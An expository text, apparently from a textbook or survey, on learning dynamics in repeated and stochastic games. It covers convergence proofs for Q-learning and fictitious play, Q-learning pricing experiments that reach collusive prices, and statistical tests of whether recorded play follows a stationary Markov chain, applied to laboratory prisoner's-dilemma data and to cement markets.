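When several players use Q-learning independently, each treating the others as part of the environment, their learning is not generally guaranteed to converge. If the learning and exploration rates are constant, the game's state and all the players' Q-tables together still form a time-homogeneous Markov chain, but its state space is enormous and it may not have a unique stationary distribution. If exploration decreases on a schedule, the chain is time-inhomogeneous.

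Such a chain sometimes has a unique long-run distribution, as in the model in *Stochastic Stability of a Recency Weighted Sampling Dynamic* (Aurell and Karreskog, 2020). People in this model respond to a sample of past play that favours recent rounds, and sometimes make mistakes. The state of the chain is the recency-weighted frequencies of the actions, which move a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest choice each round. In fictitious play, an older model in which players give every past round equal weight, the steps shrink over time, so the starting point can matter in practice and any cycles take longer and longer.

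### Schemes that provably converge

Convergence proofs usually rely on some quantities changing much more slowly than others. In two-speed versions of fictitious play, players update their beliefs about opponents quickly and their estimates of future values slowly. While the value estimates barely change, the players are in effect repeating a fixed one-round game. If that game is zero-sum, fictitious play converges to the value of the one-round game, and the slow estimates then follow Shapley's equation towards the value of the stochastic game.

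Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, credit Sayin and colleagues with a 2022 convergence proof of this kind. The proof requires that the game is zero-sum and that players observe their opponents' actions or strategies. Shapley showed in 1964 that fictitious play can cycle for ever in games that are not zero-sum, even if there is only one equilibrium.

Garrido-Merchán also distinguishes convergence of the latest strategies from convergence of their averages over time. In matching pennies, one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. In fictitious play, each player's long-run frequency of each action approaches one half, but the player's current strategy keeps switching between heads with probability 1 and tails with probability 1. A program that saved only its final strategy would therefore be easy to exploit.

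Players can also learn in batches, with each player keeping their strategy fixed for many rounds. Each player then faces a fixed Markov decision process and can estimate it accurately. Between batches, some players revise their strategies. Arslan and Yüksel proved in 2017 that a version of Q-learning with batches reaches an equilibrium with high probability in weakly acyclic games, if the batches are long enough and exploration is rare enough. A game is weakly acyclic if, from any combination of pure stationary strategies, players can reach an equilibrium by switching to best replies one player at a time. Matching pennies is not weakly acyclic, because its best replies form a cycle.

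In November 2026, Martucci and colleagues removed the requirement that exploration be rare. Their players never stop exploring and estimate the value of the exploring strategy they will use, rather than that of an ideal strategy without exploration. They also move only part of the way towards each new best reply. If the batches are long enough, play converges to an equilibrium among exploring strategies in every weakly acyclic game where some sequence of joint actions can lead from any state to any other.

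Players whose learning converges can still reach different equilibria. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with one round of memory, both permanent defection and grim trigger can be equilibria among exploring strategies. Martucci and colleagues show that smaller revisions leave the set of equilibria unchanged but change which starting points lead to each. More gradual learning can make either cooperation or defection more likely, depending on the payoffs, the discount factor and the exploration rate.

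Other proofs rely on payoffs with a special structure. Martucci and colleagues list a result for Markov potential games, in which one common function tracks any player's gain from changing strategy alone. If each player gradually adjusts their strategy to raise their own payoff, play converges at a polynomial rate. They also report a 2026 proof by Höfer and Soner for some games with continuous actions, where players need to see only the public state and their own payoffs. This proof requires strong monotonicity, a condition under which the players' separate improvements move play towards a single equilibrium.

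### Pricing algorithms

The best-known experiments with independent learners concern prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated firms that repeatedly set prices at the same time, each using its own Q-learning program. The programs had no prior knowledge of the market and could not communicate. Each program's state contained only recent prices, because a state containing the full history would have grown every round. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for every choice of parameters and continued each session until the programs' behaviour stabilised.

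In the baseline case of two identical firms, prices typically settled somewhat below the monopoly level but well above the equilibrium price of the one-round game. When one firm cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time, and then both gradually returned to their earlier prices. Collusion weakened as the number of firms rose, but remained substantial with three or four. It also persisted when the firms differed and when the market varied randomly.

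High prices alone would not have shown that the programs had learned to collude, so Calvano and colleagues also examined the strategies and found them to be optimal or nearly so. To show why prices were not enough, they point to earlier simulations by Waltman and Kaymak (2008), in which firms chose quantities. Output fell below the one-round equilibrium, raising prices, and it fell even further when the programs ignored the future and had no memory. Such programs cannot reward or punish each other, so they had probably failed to optimise.

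The main reservation is that learning typically took hundreds of thousands of rounds. 300,000 rounds would take more than 800 years at one price change a day, or about seven months at one a minute. Calvano and colleagues note that prices began to rise much earlier, but they leave the time scale as an open issue. According to Martucci and colleagues, den Boer and co-authors argued in 2026 that the required times are implausibly long.

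There is now some theory to go with the simulations. According to Martucci and colleagues, Askenazi-Golan and co-authors proved in 2026 that Q-learning converges to a strict equilibrium with limited memory if it starts close enough to one. In a strict equilibrium, any player who alone changed strategy would be worse off. Both collusive and competitive outcomes can be strict equilibria, so the result does not predict which will occur. That depends on how many starting points lead to each, which the proof does not establish.

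*How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) derives a definite prediction from a different learning rule. Players keep their strategies fixed for a long epoch, then test whether their beliefs about one another fit what they observed. A player whose belief fails the test draws a new one at random. A player whose belief passes still draws a new one occasionally, with probability ξ^f(V), where ξ is small and f(V) rises with the player's expected payoff V. If ξ = 0.01, a player with f(V) = 1 draws a new belief after 1% of passed tests, and one with f(V) = 2 after only 0.01%.

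The game's states form a Markov chain within each epoch, and the players' beliefs and strategies form a second, finite-state chain from one epoch to the next. Wang and Wu analyse the second chain by the tree method for stochastic stability, with exploration in place of mistakes. The player with the least to lose is the most likely to disrupt an arrangement, so the arrangements that last are those in which the worst-off player does best. If all players use the same f and the learning parameters are suitable, the long-run outcomes are approximate equilibria that nearly maximise the lowest payoff.

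This result implies that firms that repeatedly choose quantities will inevitably collude in the long run if they are patient, remember enough and receive accurate signals. Every stochastically stable outcome then gives even the least profitable firm more than it would earn in the one-round equilibrium. If the firms are identical, profits can come arbitrarily close to the monopoly level.

This conclusion holds only in the limit as exploration and testing errors vanish, and play can take an extremely long time to reach a stochastically stable outcome. The firms also need to know how profits depend on everyone's output, because they calculate their best replies instead of learning them by trial and error as Calvano and colleagues' programs do.

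## Testing the stationarity assumption on recorded play

In a simulation, the researcher knows the players' learning rules. An analyst studying people or firms usually has only a record of play, and has to judge from it whether a Markov chain with fixed transition probabilities is a reasonable description.

The record always yields a transition matrix. If play was in state i at the start of n(i) rounds and moved to state j after n(i, j) of them, the estimated probability of that move is n(i, j)/n(i). A record of N rounds contains about Nπ(i) visits to state i, so Chen (2026), in *Inference on Markov Chain*, gives the estimate of a probability p a standard error of about

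√(p(1−p) / (Nπ(i))).

For the two coin-tossing users of the shared stock, 1,000 rounds give a standard error of 0.011 for the 0.9 chance that a Good stock stays Good. The standard error for the 0.3 chance that a Bad stock recovers is larger, at 0.029, because the stock is Bad only a quarter of the time. These standard errors are correct only if the process is a Markov chain with constant probabilities. Anderson and Goodman (1957) developed the standard tests of that assumption in *Statistical Inference about Markov Chains*.

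### Comparing early and late rounds

If the transition probabilities are constant, they should be about the same in the two halves of a record. Suppose an analyst counts what happened after each round in which the stock was Good:

| | Stayed Good | Turned Bad |
|---|---|---|
| First half | 90 | 10 |
| Second half | 80 | 20 |

Over the whole record, the stock stayed Good 85% of the time, so a constant probability would lead us to expect 85 and 15 in each row. The chi-squared statistic adds up the squared differences between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count:

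25/85 + 25/15 + 25/85 + 25/15 = 3.92.

If the probability never changed, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. The test therefore rejects a constant probability at the 5% level.

The dependence between successive states of a Markov chain does not invalidate the test. As Chen's proof shows, each visit to Good leads to a fresh random draw with the same probabilities, so the outcomes of successive visits are independent.

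Even so, a result of 3.92 is weak evidence. If the stock had stayed Good once more in the second half, the statistic would have been 3.27. The result also depends on testing Good alone. A joint test of both states has a threshold of 5.99, so if the Bad state showed no change, the test would not reject stationarity for the same record. An analyst who tries several states, or several places to split the record, and reports the largest statistic will find "drift" in a constant process far more often than 5% of the time. With ten independent tests, the chance of at least one rejection is 40%.

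How much to believe a rejection also depends on how common drift is. Suppose one record in five drifts from 0.9 to 0.8 and the rest don't drift. With 100 visits to Good in each half, the test detects the drift about half the time. Out of 100 records, it would correctly reject about ten and wrongly reject about four, so more than a quarter of the rejections would be false alarms.

The test result depends on the number of visits as well as the size of the change, so the size has to be judged separately. If the recovery probability is 0.3, a fall from 0.9 to 0.8 lowers the long-run share of Good rounds from 75% to 60%, a large effect. With only 40 visits in each half, the same frequencies would give a statistic of 1.57, too small to reject stationarity. With 10,000 visits in each half, a fall from 0.90 to 0.89 would give a statistic of 5.3, even though the long-run share would drop by less than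 two percentage points.

### Testing for a longer memory

Anderson and Goodman's other main test checks whether the round before last helps to predict the next one once the last round is known. The analyst takes all the rounds in which the stock was Good, separates those that followed a Good round from those that followed a Bad one, and compares how often the stock stayed Good. The same comparison for Bad rounds gives a second statistic, and the threshold for the sum of the two is 5.99. With s states there are s(s−1)² independent comparisons, which is 2 for two states and 36 for the four outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma.

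This test can easily miss memory that has little effect on the state labels. When one user copied the other's last catch, Good and Bad did not form a Markov chain, yet the probability that a Good stock stays Good differs only slightly, from 0.910 if it was Good the round before to 0.925 if it was Bad. An analyst would need about 39,000 rounds to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. Grouping the same rounds by the coin-tosser's last catch instead compares probabilities of 0.8 and 1, and 100 rounds typically give a statistic of about 9. The analyst should therefore test the recorded actions as well as the states, starting with whatever the players could have been reacting to.

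The test can also reject when no player's actions depend on earlier rounds. Suppose half the players in a dataset cooperate with probability 0.9 in every round and half with probability 0.1. In the combined data, players cooperate 89% of the time after two cooperative rounds, but only 50% of the time after a defection followed by a cooperation. A longer history helps to predict the next action because it helps to identify the player's type. The remedy is to analyse the types separately rather than add more rounds to the state.

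### Records with few observations

The chi-squared thresholds are approximations for long records. Billingsley (1961) surveys the long-record case in *Statistical Methods in Markov Chains*. In *Exact goodness-of-fit tests for Markov chains*, Besag and Mondal (2013) warn that the approximations often fail when data are scarce, and offer tests that do not need them.

One test of stationarity compares the record with other sequences that have the same starting state and the same transition counts. For example, with G for Good and B for Bad, the record GGGBGB contains two moves from G to G, two from G to B and one from B to G. Only two other sequences starting in G have the same counts, GGBGGB and GBGGGB. All three are equally likely under any time-homogeneous chain, whatever its transition probabilities. The analyst can calculate a statistic for each sequence, such as the difference between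 early and late rounds, and see whether the actual record is unusual. Three sequences are too few to show anything, but longer records have so many rearrangements that a computer has to sample them.

### Early rounds and dependent observations

Estimates of long-run shares and average payoffs need more care than transition frequencies because they depend on the starting state. If the coin-tossers' stock starts Good, it is Good in 78.1% of the first 20 rounds on average, compared with 75% in the long run. Discarding the first five rounds cuts the excess from 3.1 percentage points to 0.3. In a record of 1,000 rounds the excess is 0.06 points, and discarding rounds makes almost no difference.

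Tests for constant transition probabilities do not require discarding early rounds, since a time-homogeneous chain has the same transition probabilities from the first round. Discarding those rounds can even hide the drift the analyst is looking for. If players were still learning in them, a test on the remaining rounds supports only the narrower claim that experienced players behave consistently.

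Dependence also makes an average less precise than the number of rounds suggests. In a two-state chain whose gap from the long-run probability shrinks by a factor of 0.6 a round, the correlation between the states k rounds apart is 0.6ᵏ. The variance of a long-run average is therefore larger than for independent observations by a factor of about

1 + 2(0.6 + 0.6² + 0.6³ + …) = 4.

So the average over 1,000 rounds is only as precise as an average over 250 independent ones. The 95% margin of error for the share of Good rounds is 5.4 percentage points, twice the 2.7 that a formula for independent data would give. *Pooling data across markets in dynamic Markov games* (Otsu, Pesendorfer and Takahashi, 2016) gives the corresponding variance for any number of states.

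In a two-state chain with factor λ, N rounds give about as precise an average as N(1−λ)/(1+λ) independent rounds. The same formula applies to the overall cooperation rate of two tit-for-tat players who err 1% of the time. Their λ is 0.98, so a match of 1,000 rounds is equivalent to only about ten independent ones. If λ is negative, the state tends to alternate and the average is more precise than with independent data. At λ = −0.6, 1,000 rounds are equivalent to 4,000 independent ones.

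No single record length is therefore enough for every chain. YoungStatS's *Minimax Estimation and Identity Testing of Markov Chains* (2022) explains that the data needed to estimate or test a chain depend on its number of states, its stationary distribution and how fast it mixes. For instance, if a state occurs in 1% of rounds, it takes about 10,000 rounds to observe it 100 times.

### What a single record cannot show

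A record of a million rounds between two tit-for-tat players who open with cooperation and never err would pass every test, but it would not show the other recurrent classes. An analyst who predicted from this record that all tit-for-tat pairs average a payoff of 3 would be wrong about pairs that open differently.

The test needs records from several starting points. An experimenter can choose these, for example by starting matches from each of the four outcomes. With field data, the analyst has to use whatever starts occurred. If one start in ten leads to a particular class, the analyst needs 29 independent records for a 95% chance of seeing that class at least once. Chen makes the related point that a single record, however long, contains only one initial state, so estimating the distribution of initial states takes many records, which can be short.

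A record of play also cannot prove that a class is permanent. If both players cooperate in all 1,000 recorded rounds, a 0.3% chance of leaving mutual cooperation in each round is still compatible with the data at the usual 95% level. Cooperation would then last about 333 rounds on average, and the long-run average payoff could be very different from 3.

### Repeated games in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments provide many starting points because subjects play one match after another with different partners. Experimenters usually stop each match at random, as in Shapley's model, to imitate a game with no fixed end. The matches are often short (a continuation probability of 3/4 gives an average of four rounds), so researchers have to combine the transitions from many matches and subjects.

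One way to identify strategies is to work backwards from the choices. The researcher lists candidate strategies, assumes that each subject follows one of them but errs with probability ε, and finds the population shares and error rate that make the data most likely. A strategy that correctly predicts h of a subject's m choices has likelihood

(1−ε)ʰ εᵐ⁻ʰ.

Suppose tit-for-tat predicts 19 of a subject's 20 choices and grim trigger predicts 16. At ε = 0.05, the choices are 19³, or about 6,900, times as likely under tit-for-tat. But if both players cooperated throughout, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and unconditional cooperation predict every choice equally well. The estimates then depend on the matches in which somebody defected. *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data* reports an experiment in which people tried to work out strategies from records of play. They tended to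 infer punishment strategies when several strategies fitted equally well.

Another approach is to ask subjects for their strategies. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2010), in *Strategy Choice In The Infinitely Repeated Prisoners Dilemma*, had them design strategies that then played in their place. Asking for a strategy had a negligible effect on behaviour, which suggests that the answers were informative. Subjects often chose tit-for-tat and grim trigger, but rarely win-stay lose-shift, despite its success in evolutionary models. In the published version, *Strategy Choice in The Infinitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2019), most of the chosen strategies were always defect, tit-for-tat or grim trigger. All three fit a Markov chain whose state is the last outcome.

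The mix of strategies can change as subjects gain experience. In an experiment that the same two economists published in 2011, 266 students played many matches in one of six versions of the game. Players earned 25 points each for mutual defection and 32, 40 or 48 each for mutual cooperation, depending on the version. A lone defector earned 50 and the other player 12. Matches continued after each round with probability 1/2 or 3/4. Grim trigger can sustain cooperation if this probability is at least 0.72 when mutual cooperation earns 32 points, 0.4 when it earns 40, and 0.08 when it earns 48. Cooperation therefore could not be an equilibrium in the version with 32 points and a probability of 1/2. As subjects gained experience, cooperation fell to a low level in that version and rose to a high level in the most favourable version, with 48 points and a probability of 3/4.

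Combining early and late matches from such an experiment would give a transition matrix that describes neither beginners nor experienced players. The analyst should compare transition frequencies between matches as well as within them. The analyst should also avoid treating each choice as an independent observation, since each subject makes many choices and subjects in the same session influence one another.

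In the later paper *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2021) also measured subjects' beliefs about the other player's next action. They found these beliefs generally accurate, but somewhat too pessimistic early in games with no fixed end and too optimistic late in games with a known last round.

### Do different markets follow the same process?

Economists who study competition between firms often have data on many local markets but only for a few years, so they pool the markets to estimate one set of transition probabilities. Pooling is valid only if every market follows the same process. This condition can fail even if the markets are identical, because firms in different markets may be playing different equilibria.

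Otsu and colleagues propose three kinds of test. The first compares each market's transition frequencies with the pooled frequencies, much as Anderson and Goodman compare periods. The second compares the long-run share of time spent in each state. The third checks whether the pooled matrix correctly predicts where markets go from a given starting state. This third test can be used for new industries that have not settled down, or for games with absorbing states.

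They tried the tests on a simulated game in which two firms decide each period whether to operate in a market. The game has several equilibria, and the simulations used two of them. With 40 markets and 20 periods, the tests detected the mixture in the following shares of 1,000 simulated datasets:

| Markets in the less common equilibrium | Transition frequencies | Long-run shares | Prediction from the start |
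|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 44.6% | 89.0% | 36.5% |
| One in ten | 16.0% | 45.5% | 26.0% |

Comparing long-run shares works best here because it requires estimating fewer quantities, but it cannot distinguish processes with the same stationary distribution. CRAN's *an introduction to markovchain package*, a software guide, illustrates this with a "lazy" version of a weather chain that stays in the same state more often. A lazy version of the shared stock might stay Good with probability 0.95 and recover with probability 0.15. It would still be Good 75% of the time, but Good spells would last 20 rounds on average instead of 10. Otsu and colleagues therefore recommend testing the long-run shares first, then the transition or choice frequencies if the first test finds no difference.

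Otsu and colleagues applied the tests to American cement producers, using data from a 2012 study by Stephen Ryan that covers 23 regional markets from 1980 to 1998. Ryan had assumed that all markets followed one equilibrium before the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act and another afterwards. Otsu and colleagues took each market's total production capacity as its state, divided into 50 bands of 250,000 tons. That allows 2,500 transitions between states, but the data for the 23 markets contain only 230 transitions up to 1990.

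With so few data, the answer depends on how the researcher calculates the threshold. Otsu and colleagues simulated new datasets from the pooled estimates. Bugni, Bunting and Ura (2020), in *Testing homogeneity in dynamic discrete games in finite samples*, used the same data and the same two transition statistics, but compared them with rearrangements of the actual record, extending Besag and Mondal's approach to many markets. The table gives p-values, the probability of a result at least as extreme if all markets followed the same process:

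| Test | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Transition frequencies, Otsu and colleagues | 0.009 and 0.010 | 0.089 and 0.055 |
| Long-run shares, Otsu and colleagues | 0.330 | 0.599 |
| Prediction from the start, Otsu and colleagues | 0.125 | 0.619 |
| Transition frequencies, Bugni and colleagues | 0.17 and 0.07 | 0.62 and 0.56 |

Otsu and colleagues clearly reject pooling for the earlier period when they test transitions, but they find no significant difference in long-run shares. They suggest that the markets may have had different transition probabilities but similar long-run distributions. When they divided the markets by population, the evidence against pooling came mainly from the eight largest. They caution that the samples are small and that retesting subgroups after a rejection is not statistically justified. A rejection doesn't show whether firms were playing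 different equilibria or the markets differed in some way the model left out.

Bugni and colleagues' test finds no significant difference in either period. Its error rate is more reliable in short records than that of Otsu and colleagues' transition tests. In simulations with 20 identical markets and five periods, it wrongly rejected pooling in about 5% of cases, compared with 6% to 14% for the transition tests. But it has little power with so little data. When half of 20 simulated markets followed one equilibrium and half the other for ten periods, it detected the difference only 9% to 14% of the time. Its failure to reject pooling for the cement markets is therefore weak evidence that they all followed the same process.
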